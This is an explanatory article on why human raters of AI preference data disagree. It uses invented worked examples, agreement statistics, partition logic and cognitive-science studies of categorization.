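# Annotator disagreement and non-nested label schemes in preference data

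## How two raters can sort the same conversation differently

Developers train AI assistants partly on preference data. To produce it, annotators, or raters, read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, often with labels or scores attached. Raters often disagree, sometimes because of carelessness or taste, and sometimes because they sort the same conversation into different categories before they compare any responses. A label scheme is the set of categories a rater may assign and the rules for assigning them. Two raters can use the same category names but follow different schemes. If neither scheme is just a finer version of the other, the two are non-nested, and splitting a few categories further will not reconcile them.

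### The deposit conversation

A user writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit and that she can't sleep because of it. The assistant produces two responses. The first tells her to ask the landlord for a written list of deductions, keep copies, and file a small claim if he refuses. The second starts with her lost sleep, acknowledges how upset she is, and mentions the deposit in one line at the end. Rater A labels the conversation as a legal question and prefers the first response, while Rater B labels it as a person in distress and prefers the second.

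The project's guidelines told both raters to mark "sensitive" conversations, and both marked this one. A marks conversations about law, money or health, where bad advice could harm the user, while B marks conversations in which the user is distressed. Only A would mark a calm question about the notice period in a lease, and only B would mark a message about loneliness after a move. Someone auditing the deposit record would see identical labels and opposite preferences, with nothing to suggest that the labels were related to the disagreement.

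Both readings turn up in real projects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses "sensitive conversations" in B's sense, to mean those with users in mental distress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In a separate, undated post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI described work on self-harm and harm to others. Both projects cover self-harm, but only the first covers psychosis and only the second covers harm to others. These are project scopes, not definitions of "sensitive", but a rater who learned the word from one post would mark different conversations from a rater who learned it from the other.

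A single label can also cover both readings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters flag requests for advice in "high-risk areas", meaning medicine, law, finance and insurance. Their two examples are a question from someone who feels depressed or suicidal and a question about which stock to buy. Raters skip any task they flag, so they would probably never have compared responses to the deposit conversation.

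### How choices become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer usually buys this data. The developer and a vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents of priorities and corner cases. The vendor's raters then deliver weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Outsiders normally don't see the instructions, as Lambert points out in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, so they cannot check what a word like "sensitive" meant to the raters who applied it.

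Raters can score one response at a time, say from 1 to 5, or compare responses with each other. Most developers train on the comparisons and keep the scores as side information. Comparisons usually use a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Wang and colleagues used six grades without a tie, plus an option for "neither response is valid", and collected three to five independent answers per sample, each with a one- or two-sentence justification. For training, developers commonly reduce all this to one chosen and one rejected response. "Chosen" means only that the rater thought it better than the alternative on screen, so both could be poor.

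A reward model learns from these pairs to give each response to a prompt a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The predicted chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores, through a formula Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Developers then use the score to train the assistant or to select among its outputs. According to Lambert, that single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's culture and the interface the rater worked in. For the deposit pair, A's and B's records push the gap in opposite directions, and the model cannot learn that the two raters were answering different questions.

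Labels and rubrics record some of the information that a choice between two responses leaves out. Besides comparing responses, raters for HelpSteer3-Preference scored each one from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as an unwarranted refusal. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, against which a rater or a model judges a response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the simplest form, in which the reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores.

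Suppose the deposit rubric has two criteria, "explains how to recover the deposit" and "responds to the user's distress". The first response scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, as A might set them, the first response wins by 0.69 to 0.48. With the weights swapped, as B might set them, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.41. A and B can agree on every criterion score and still disagree about the winner, but the rubric lets us see that the disagreement comes from the weights. The rubric helps much less if A and B interpret "responds to the user's distress" differently.

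### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It runs high whenever one answer is common, since two people who rarely tick a box will mostly match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates of using each category, summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

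Raters A and B each mark 20 of 100 conversations as sensitive, and 10 of those are the same. They agree on these 10 and on the 70 that neither marks, so raw agreement is 80%. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Two other raters, C and D, share a criterion but apply different thresholds. C marks 28 conversations, and D marks only the 8 clearest of those.

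| Raters (invented figures) | Both mark | Only first marks | Only second marks | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, different criteria | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.375 |
| C and D, same criterion, different strictness | 8 | 20 | 0 | 72 | 80% | 0.365 |

Raters A and B have the same raw agreement as raters C and D, and nearly the same kappa, but only C and D could settle their difference by adjusting a threshold. The counts suggest this because C marks everything that D marks.

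Kappa can also mislead when a category is rare. In a check of the material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa was 0. On another question they agreed 97.75% of the time, against 97.77% expected by chance, for a kappa of −0.010. Neither kappa shows that the annotators rated badly, because the rare category came up too seldom to tell whether they agreed on it.

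Percent agreement is also hard to interpret on its own. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in mental-health conversations agreed 71–77% of the time. If the judgement was pass or fail and each clinician passed half the answers, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If each clinician passed four fifths of the answers, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.19.

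An agreement figure also depends on how the data was filtered before the figure was computed. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted so that large gaps on the scale count more than small ones. For each sample, they first kept the three answers closest to one another, then dropped the sample if those three differed by more than two points. They attribute part of the result to this filtering. If three of five raters had scored the deposit pair −2, favoring A, and the other two had scored it +2, favoring B, the filter would discard the two scores for B as outliers, and the sample would enter the dataset with perfect agreement.

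Raters seem to agree less when their judgements are unfiltered. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently judged each conversation turn, and all five gave the same label on only about 25% of items. Unanimity is a demanding test, though, because five independent raters who each give the most common answer three times in four would all agree on about 24% of items.

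### Five sources of disagreement

Low agreement can come from vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes. For preference data a division by what goes on between the raters is more useful:

- A slip is an answer the rater would take back at once. A meant to click the first response and clicked the second.
- Unstable answers come from a rater who reads the pair properly both times and still picks the steps on Monday and the sympathy on Thursday.
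- A shifted cut-off means that raters use the same criterion and draw the line at different points. If both took "sensitive" to mean distress, one might require talk of self-harm while the other counted a lost night's sleep, and the lenient rater would mark everything the strict one did.
- Crossing criteria means that raters use different criteria under the same label, so each marks conversations the other leaves out. This is the case of A and B.
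- A difference in values can remain between people who sort the item alike. Two raters may agree that the user has a legal problem and is in distress, and disagree about what an assistant should give her first.

Crossing criteria and different values look the same in a table of choices, because each makes a rater consistently favor one kind of response. The two also can't be fully separated, since what a person cares about affects what she notices. Lambert's open questions include whether raters follow the instructions or their own values, and whether their disagreement is noise or signal.

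Slips and unstable answers can cause disagreement on their own, so measuring them helps show how much disagreement needs a deeper explanation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had participants compare answers to their own ChatGPT queries, written with and without access to their personal memories. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour, which gives a loose upper bound on the slips they could catch. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better.

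So a rater agreed with herself 68% of the time, on a small sample. Two different raters would also agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if they shared the same leaning on every pair and each departed from it at random one time in five. When a team sees 68% agreement between its raters, the disagreements may therefore be random rather than a sign of different worldviews.

Instability need not be random, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the task months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, using much the same sequence of labels shifted by one step. The study covers only one reader and an unusual kind of text, but it shows that a person's labels can change even when the boundaries she draws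 stay about the same.

### The same thing happens with fish and sports

Psychologists have also found crossing criteria outside annotation projects, in students sorting everyday nouns. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) gave 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven eight categories with 24 candidate items each, a mix of clear members, clear non-members and borderline cases. The students answered yes or no for every item. Verheyen and Storms call a difference in cut-offs "vagueness" and a difference in criteria "ambiguity", and they wanted to tell the two apart from the answers alone.

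The method relies on the order of the items. If everyone thinks a sport is something physically demanding and people differ only over how demanding it must be, then one ranking of activities fits everybody, and each person accepts the activities above their own threshold. Hiking is more demanding than darts, so nobody accepts darts and rejects hiking, except through carelessness. People who think of a sport as something with rules and competition will accept darts and reject hiking, because they rank the activities differently. Moving the threshold can't turn one ranking into the other.

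The model gives the probability that person c, who belongs to group g, accepts item i:

P(yes) = e^(α_g(β_gi − θ_c)) / (1 + e^(α_g(β_gi − θ_c)))

Here β_gi is the item's position in that group's ranking, θ_c is the person's cut-off, and α_g sets how sharply the probability of accepting an item changes near the cut-off. The analysis infers each person's group from their answers. In one sports group, darts was at 0.38 and hiking at −1.25, while in the other, darts was at −0.95 and hiking at 0.45. If we set α to 1 for illustration, a member of the first group with a cut-off of 0 accepts darts with probability 0.59 and hiking with probability 0.22. For a stricter member with a cut-off of 1, the probabilities fall to 0.35 and 0.10, but darts still ranks above hiking. A member of the second group with a cut-off of 0 accepts darts with probability 0.28 and hiking with probability 0.61, so the order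 reverses.

Verheyen and Storms chose the number of groups for each category by fitting models with one to five groups and comparing them on the Bayesian information criterion, which combines fit with a penalty for each extra parameter (lower is better). Each added group requires 24 more item positions, which count as parameters, so a few unusual raters cannot justify a separate group. For sports, the criterion fell from 3531 with one group to 3290 with two, then rose to 3413 with three. For fruits, it rose from 3304 with one group to 3464 with two.

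| Category | Groups | Share of students in each | Correlation between groups' item positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | all | none to compare |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Five of the eight categories needed more than one set of criteria. In the sports category, the two groups agreed on most activities but split over a few, mainly hiking, darts, chess and billiards. For those activities, the one-group model predicted acceptance rates between the two groups' actual rates, so it described neither group accurately.

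In a second study, other students listed attributes that matter for each category, and five judged which attributes applied to which items. Verheyen and Storms used this information to see which attributes each group weighed. Both sports groups gave weight to physical activity, but only the group more inclined to count darts as a sport also gave weight to attributes such as having rules. Both fish groups considered whether an animal lives under water but weighed other attributes differently. The smaller group was likely to count oysters and clams as fish, while the larger group placed them among the non-fish. Verheyen and Storms concede that their method may impose discrete groups on weights that really vary continuously. They also could not tell whether a student would use the same criteria on another day.

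People seem to be poor at noticing such differences. Evidence comes from *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), by Marti, Wu and colleagues in Celeste Kidd's group at the University of California, Berkeley. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about ten common animals and half about ten US politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of the other animals or politicians, and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target. Every question appeared twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would answer as they did.

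People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. The reported reliability between people averaged 50%, which the researchers interpreted as meaning that two strangers are as likely to disagree as agree. For some concepts it was as low as 33%. Pairwise agreement on two-option questions can't average that low in groups this large, so the measure is probably not raw agreement as defined above. The researchers then grouped people using a clustering model that is biased toward few clusters and allows for the 12% of inconsistent answers. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They extended the count to the wider population with a method ecologists use to estimate unseen species, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people share a variant was 14% to 70% for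 animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

At most levels of true agreement, participants guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. In a second experiment, 1,000 people were asked yes-or-no questions about the features of animals and politicians. The counts were similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

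Verheyen and Storms found one to three groups, while Marti and colleagues found a dozen or more variants, and neither total is the number of criteria people use in general. Marti and colleagues' clustering doesn't account for how strict each person is. In their yes-or-no experiment, someone who says yes readily could be put in a separate cluster for that reason alone, whereas Verheyen and Storms would have recorded a lower cut-off for that person. The finding about awareness applies to annotation more directly than the counts do. If B assumes that most people mean what she means by "sensitive", she will sincerely say yes when asked whether the instruction is clear.

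Participants in both studies judged single nouns rather than comparing AI responses. They had no context, written definition or training, and Verheyen and Storms included borderline items on purpose. The proportions from these studies therefore can't show how much of the disagreement in a preference dataset comes from crossing criteria. They also don't show whether people who sort a conversation differently go on to prefer different responses, as A and B do. Preference raters also have guidelines, which help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports that the share of examples on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75 after the annotation instructions were improved. The experts still disagreed on a quarter of the examples, even though they were answering a yes-or-no question about whether a response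 was right.

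## Categories as partitions, and when two schemes do not nest

Better guidelines help most when a team knows exactly what its raters do differently, and partitions let the team describe those differences precisely. A partition divides a set of items into non-empty groups, called blocks or cells, so that every item is in exactly one group. A rater who gives every conversation exactly one label partitions the conversations, with one cell for each label used.

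Label names don't affect the partition. If A wrote "sensitive" wherever B wrote "not sensitive", and the other way round, they would never agree on a label, but they would still have the same partition, and a one-line script could convert A's labels into B's. In the deposit example, A and B use the same label names for different cells.

### Refining and combining schemes

One scheme refines another if any two items that share a label in the first also share a label in the second. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives the definition in symbols: π refines ρ if x ≡π y always implies x ≡ρ y, where x ≡π y means that x and y are in the same cell of partition π. Every cell of the finer scheme therefore fits inside a single cell of the coarser one. A scheme with the labels "housing law", "employment law" and "other" refines one with only "law" and "other". A team can always turn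 the finer labels into the coarser ones, but it can't go back without rereading the conversations. Two schemes nest when one of them refines the other.

*What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) explains two ways to combine schemes that don't nest. The common refinement keeps every distinction that either scheme makes, and its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one scheme and a cell of the other. The finest common coarsening keeps only distinctions that both schemes make, and its cells are formed by merging overlapping cells from the two schemes until no overlaps remain.

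*Complementarity in Social Measurement* (Svozil, 2026) illustrates both constructions with an invented example. A firm has four types of job applicant and assesses them in two ways, with a written test and an interview, which use the same three result labels.

| Applicant type | Written test | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1: strong in analysis and with people | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| 2: strong in analysis only | Adequate | At-risk |
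| 3: strong with people only | At-risk | Adequate |
| 4: still developing in both | At-risk | At-risk |

"At-risk" covers types 3 and 4 on the written test but types 2 and 4 in the interview, so neither scheme refines the other. Their common refinement separates all four types. For example, an applicant rated "Adequate" on the test and "At-risk" in the interview can only be type 2. The finest common coarsening merges types 2, 3 and 4, because the two "At-risk" cells overlap at type 4. A firm that kept only the distinctions supported by both assessments could therefore only distinguish type 1 from the rest.

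Svozil adds a restriction: the firm can use only one assessment per applicant, because taking the first would distort the second. The common refinement is still defined, but the firm can never observe where any applicant falls in it. He calls this complementarity, a term from quantum physics, although in his examples every applicant has a definite type and only the firm's view is limited. Annotation projects usually don't face this restriction, since one rater can answer two questions about the same conversation, or two raters can answer one each. The deposit conversation also has a definite description, since it contains both a legal question and a distressed user, and A and B can accept both facts.

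In another of Svozil's examples, three legal codes classify six uses of land. Statutory law prohibits clearing forest for any purpose, while customary law permits clearing for subsistence farming and restricts commercial logging. Svozil concludes that no "master code" could preserve all the distinctions, but a list of the six uses would, because the statutory and customary codes together separate every use from every other. Someone would still have to decide whether a subsistence farmer may clear the forest, since one code prohibits it and the other permits it. Likewise, the common refinement of A's and B's schemes identifies the user as distressed and in legal difficulty but does not determine how to respond to her.

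These operations are called "join" and "meet", but authors differ on which name goes with which operation. *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics* (2026) describes Ellerman's convention, which ranks finer partitions higher, so that the join is the common refinement and the meet is the finest common coarsening. *The Logic of Partitions* (2009) defends this order because it matches the ordinary logic of subsets. But *Negation and Implication in Partition Logic* (2020) notes that textbooks such as Birkhoff's and Grätzer's use the opposite order, which swaps the two names. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* follows Grätzer. Writing "common refinement" in full is safer.

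### Shifted cut-offs and crossing criteria

In a hypothetical batch of 100 conversations, 20 involve a distressed user with a legal question, 30 involve a calm user with a legal question, 10 involve a user distressed about something else, and 40 involve neither a legal question nor distress. Rater A marks the 50 legal conversations as "sensitive", and rater B marks the 30 with distressed users. A new rater, C, applies A's criterion much more strictly and marks only the 10 gravest legal conversations.

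| Raters (invented figures) | Both mark | Only A marks | Only the other marks | Neither marks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, crossing criteria | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 0.2 |
| A and C, shifted cut-off | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 60% | 0.2 |

Chance agreement is 0.5 for both pairs, so each has a kappa of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. As in the earlier table of invented figures, the pairs differ only in how their disagreements split, which is 30 to 10 between A and B and 40 to 0 between A and C.

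The two schemes do not nest, even though A also marks every conversation that C marks "sensitive". For one scheme to refine another, each of its cells must fit inside a cell of the other. C's "not sensitive" cell holds 40 conversations that A marks and 50 that A leaves unmarked, so it doesn't fit inside either of A's cells. A's "sensitive" cell doesn't fit inside either of C's. Two different yes/no schemes can never nest if each rater uses both answers, because a scheme that properly refines another must have more cells, and both have two.

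Two schemes can be non-nested because their cut-offs differ or because their criteria cross, and we have to look at their common refinement to tell which. The common refinement of A and C has three cells: 10 grave legal conversations, 40 other legal ones and the remaining 50. These cells form a scale, which A and C each divide once, at different points.

For A and B, the common refinement has four cells, of 20, 30, 10 and 40 conversations, and no single scale fits both A and B. A marks the calm legal conversations but not the distressed non-legal ones, so A's cut requires the calm legal ones to rank higher. B's cut requires the reverse. Crossing criteria can also leave fewer than four cells, for example if no conversation in the batch is both legal and distressed, but the two orders still conflict as long as each rater marks something that the other leaves out.

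The finest common coarsening keeps only the distinctions that raters share, so in both cases it would leave a team with none. A's marked cell overlaps both of B's cells, and so does A's unmarked cell, so everything merges into a single group of 100. The same happens with A and C, and with any two different yes/no schemes.

### How much one rater's label says about another's

Suppose the team has A's labels for all 100 conversations and wants to predict B's. B marked 20 of the 50 conversations that A marked, and 10 of the 50 that A didn't. In both groups B more often answered "not sensitive", so the best guess is always "not sensitive", which is right 30 + 40 = 70 times. The best guess and its accuracy would be the same without A's labels. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other, is about 0.035 bits, or about 4% of the 0.88 bits of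 uncertainty in B's label.

The best-guess test alone doesn't show that the criteria cross. For C's labels, too, the best guess is always "not sensitive", and it is right 90 times with or without A's labels. But C never marks a conversation that A leaves unmarked, so A's labels determine C's for half the batch. For the other half, the team only has to judge how serious the legal problem is, using the criterion that A already uses. To recover B's labels, someone has to check whether the user is distressed in all 100 conversations.

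The team can still estimate B's totals. If it gives each conversation that A marked a 40% chance of having B's mark, and each of the others a 20% chance, it expects 50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.2 = 30 marks, which is correct. But it can't tell which 30 conversations have them. The percentages also hold only for batches with the same mix, so a batch with more frightened tenants would need different percentages.

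Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Memory*, work out when this kind of conversion fails completely. Their preprint is about artificial agents whose sensors change, which changes the distinctions they can draw and forces them to carry their beliefs from old categories to new ones. They prove that if every old category is spread over the new ones in the same proportions, the converted belief is the same whatever the agent believed before. This would happen in our batch if 15 of A's 50 marked conversations and 15 of the 50 unmarked ones were distressed. Every conversation would then have a 30% chance of B's mark. The preprint's remedy is to keep a record of what each old category contained. For annotation, this means storing the conversations and the raters' reasons along with the labels.

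Ho and colleagues also set a limit on how well a single scheme can serve two purposes. They count mismatches between two schemes, which are pairs of items that one scheme groups together and the other separates. The 100 conversations form 4,950 pairs, and A and B mismatch on 2,400 of them. Any single scheme must therefore have at least 2,400 mismatches with A and B combined. The common refinement has exactly that many, 1,000 with A and 1,400 with B.

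This limit matters less for annotation because the count treats an extra distinction as an error. All of the common refinement's mismatches are extra distinctions, which can be removed by merging cells. Merging the two legal cells, and separately the two others, recovers A's scheme exactly. A compromise that discards distinctions can have the same total number of mismatches, but nobody can recover the discarded distinctions from its labels.

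### Why experience leads people to different partitions

In *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, Fryer and Jackson (2008) explain how two sensible people like A and B could come to have different criteria. In their model, a person remembers past experiences as lists of attributes, each coded 0 or 1, and has fewer categories than there are kinds of experience. Each category has a prototype, the average of its members. The person matches each new experience to the closest category and expects what its prototype suggests.

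The best set of categories, in this model, keeps experiences as close as possible to their prototypes. Fryer and Jackson measure the distance on each attribute and add up the results. For a category of n experiences, an attribute that n₊ of them have and n₋ of them lack contributes

2 × n₊ × n₋ / n

An attribute adds nothing to the total if all members of a category share it, and adds the most if they split evenly on it. The person chooses the categories with the smallest total.

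In Fryer and Jackson's example, an employer has met 90 white and 10 Black workers, with high and low skill equally common in both groups. With three categories, the smallest total is 5, which comes from separating the white workers by skill and putting all the Black workers together. Separating all workers by skill first, and then dividing one skill level by race, gives 9. The employer therefore expects a highly skilled Black worker to have average skill, even though the model includes no dislike of Black workers.

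With only two categories, the same employer would sort everyone by skill and ignore race. The third category takes Black workers from both of these instead of splitting one, so the three-category scheme doesn't refine the two-category one. A rater who learns to draw more distinctions may likewise reorganise her old categories, and then her earlier labels can't be determined from her later ones.

We can apply the model to A and B by giving them different careers. A used to work at an advice desk, where half the questions were legal and one person in ten was distressed. B used to work on a helpline, where half the callers were distressed and one in ten had a legal question. Each remembers 100 conversations and has two categories.

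| Remembered conversations (invented figures) | Legal and distressed | Legal, calm | Distressed only | Neither | Total if sorted by law | Total if sorted by distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, advice desk | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 18 | 50 |
| B, helpline | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 18 |

If A sorts by law, each category has 45 questions from calm people and 5 from distressed people and contributes 2 × 45 × 5 / 50 = 9, for a total of 18. If A sorts by distress, the calm category has 45 legal questions and 45 others, and it alone contributes 45. B's figures are the same with the two attributes swapped. A and B follow the same procedure, but each does best by ignoring the attribute that seldom varied in past work, so their partitions cross.

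How a person sorts depends on what she needs to predict as well as what she has seen. Fryer and Jackson allow some attributes to count more than others. Given A's memories, sorting by distress is better only if a mistake about distress counts more than about 2.8 times (50 / 18) as much as a mistake about law. Guidelines could, in principle, change how A sorts if they put great weight on distress, but a mild reminder would not be enough.

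The best categories can also change abruptly. In one of Fryer and Jackson's examples, a person has 338 experiences of four kinds and sorts them into two categories. Adding twenty experiences of one kind changes which kinds are grouped together. If raters resemble the model at all, a rater's scheme could change partway through a long project, after a run of similar conversations.

Fryer and Jackson also imagine three observers, each of whom associates "tough" with a different pair of three visible attributes. Someone with just one of these pairs fits one observer's prototype exactly and differs from each of the other two prototypes in two attributes. Someone with all three attributes differs from every prototype in only one, so all three observers may call that person tough. Clear cases in annotation guidelines can hide differences between annotators in the same way. If the example of a "sensitive"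 conversation involves a lawsuit, a sobbing user and talk of self-harm, A and B will both accept it and learn nothing about each other's criteria.

Fryer and Jackson don't test the model directly, but they cite research on recognising faces as consistent with it. In one experiment, white basketball fans recognised Black faces about as well as Black participants did, while white people who didn't follow the sport did worse. This supports the link between exposure and finer distinctions, but recognising faces is a very different task from labeling conversations.

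*Categorization in Games* (Jehiel and Mohlin, 2025) presents a later model that gives perception a larger role and doesn't fix the number of categories. People group situations that seem similar to them, while trying to keep enough observations in each category to predict reliably, so common situations can get their own category and rare ones share one. Each person's sense of similarity comes from culture and psychology, which the model takes as given. Matching raters on work experience therefore wouldn't guarantee that they form the same partition.

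### Where the partition model falls short

When a form allows exactly one label per item, each rater's answers always partition the items, but the rater's own concept may be much less tidy. The encyclopedia article *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) reviews evidence that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. For example, most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. When people in one study looked at a man of middling height among taller and shorter ones, 45% agreed that he was both tall and not tall, and 54% agreed that he was neither, answers that a yes/no form cannot record.

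Precise definitions don't remove the problem. Lupyan reports that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than one with equal sides, and are more likely to doubt that it is a real triangle. Raters with a careful written definition of "sensitive" may still hesitate over less typical cases that meet it.

Partitions can represent part of this. If a rater's concept comes in degrees, each cut-off gives a different yes/no partition, and the marked cells fit inside one another, as C's fits inside A's. If a single rater's cut-off moved from day to day, her marked cells would therefore still nest. Two raters who rank the conversations differently, like the two sports groups that Verheyen and Storms found, have criteria that cross for most choices of cut-off.

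Prototypes cause less trouble, since assigning each item to its closest prototype produces a partition, apart from ties. But the label doesn't record how close the item was, so a conversation almost halfway between a typical legal question and a typical cry for help gets the same label as a typical one. People remember both particular examples and averages. Lupyan notes that they tend to classify items they have seen before more accurately than the prototype, so the conversations used in a training session may influence raters more than the rule they were meant to illustrate.

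Overlapping categories cause a practical problem when a form allows only one label. Suppose A and B now agree completely about which conversations are legal and which are distressed, but must label each one "legal", "distress" or "other". A gives priority to law and B to distress. A's totals are 50, 10 and 40, while B's are 30, 30 and 40. They disagree on the 20 conversations that are both, and kappa is 0.70. Every conversation that B labels "legal" is also "legal" for A, so the counts for that label look as if B had a stricter cut-off, even though A and B have the same idea of what is legal. If the form let them tick both boxes, their answers would match on all 100 conversations, and the four patterns of ticks would be the four cells of the common refinement.

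Context is harder to accommodate. Lupyan reviews research in which people judged gray closer to white than to black when thinking about hair, but closer to black when thinking about clouds. A message like "I can't do this anymore" might be about a spreadsheet or a marriage, depending on the earlier turns. Fryer and Jackson handle this by treating meetings with the same person in different circumstances as separate objects. An annotation team can likewise treat the message and everything before it as one item, provided all raters see the same history.

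The task is also part of the context that shapes how people categorize. People hear speech sounds as more sharply divided into categories when they must choose between two letters than when the task doesn't require a choice. In some studies, East Asian participants more often grouped a cow with milk and Western participants more often grouped it with a goat, but small changes to the materials or instructions could produce either grouping. Some apparently stable differences between raters may therefore come from how each rater understood the task.

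A more radical possibility is that asking the question helps create the answer, so no settled category exists beforehand. Svozil describes a survey that could detect this. It has five answer categories arranged in a ring, and nobody can belong to two neighboring ones. People with fixed profiles can each belong to at most two of the five, so the shares in the five categories can't add up to more than 2. Models borrowed from quantum theory allow a total up to √5, or about 2.24. Svozil's scenarios are constructed, and he reports no survey with a total above 2.

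People who name things differently can still see much the same similarities between them. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese group boxes, jars and other containers differently when they name them. Yet Lupyan reports that these naming differences didn't predict how the speakers sorted the containers by similarity. A and B, who use "sensitive" for different conversations, might likewise sort conversations by similarity in much the same way.

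## Finding out why raters disagree

We know that A's and B's criteria cross because the criteria are given in the example. A team with real raters starts with only their labels and has to work out how each rater chose them, using the labels and whatever else it collects. Two recent studies of preference data give some idea of what such a team is likely to find.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper counts a one-point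 gap between two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. They called a pair "diverging" if the annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had chosen a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverge, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so such opposed preferences are more common in HelpSteer2 even though it has less divergence overall. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

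The researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an example can have several causes. The last column, which is not part of their taxonomy, gives a rough judgement of whether each cause is a difference of category or of taste.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Category or taste? |
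|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Category |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Could be either |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Mostly taste |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Often category |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Category or values |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Category |
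| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Category or values |
| Refusals | Both refuse | 20% | 0% | Taste or values |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% | Neither |

Underspecified prompts produce the clearest differences of category between raters. For example, one user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Raters who prefer different responses have probably interpreted the request differently. Disagreements about a response's complexity often arise the same way, because a rater has to decide whether someone asking about Schrödinger's cat is a beginner.

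Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement and the hardest to classify. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who reads this as a quick question will want the short answer, while one who reads it as a request for shopping advice may want the long one. But a rater might also prefer the short answer out of a dislike for long ones. All three reasons leave the same kind of record, so nobody can tell from the records what share of disagreement comes from raters categorizing requests differently.

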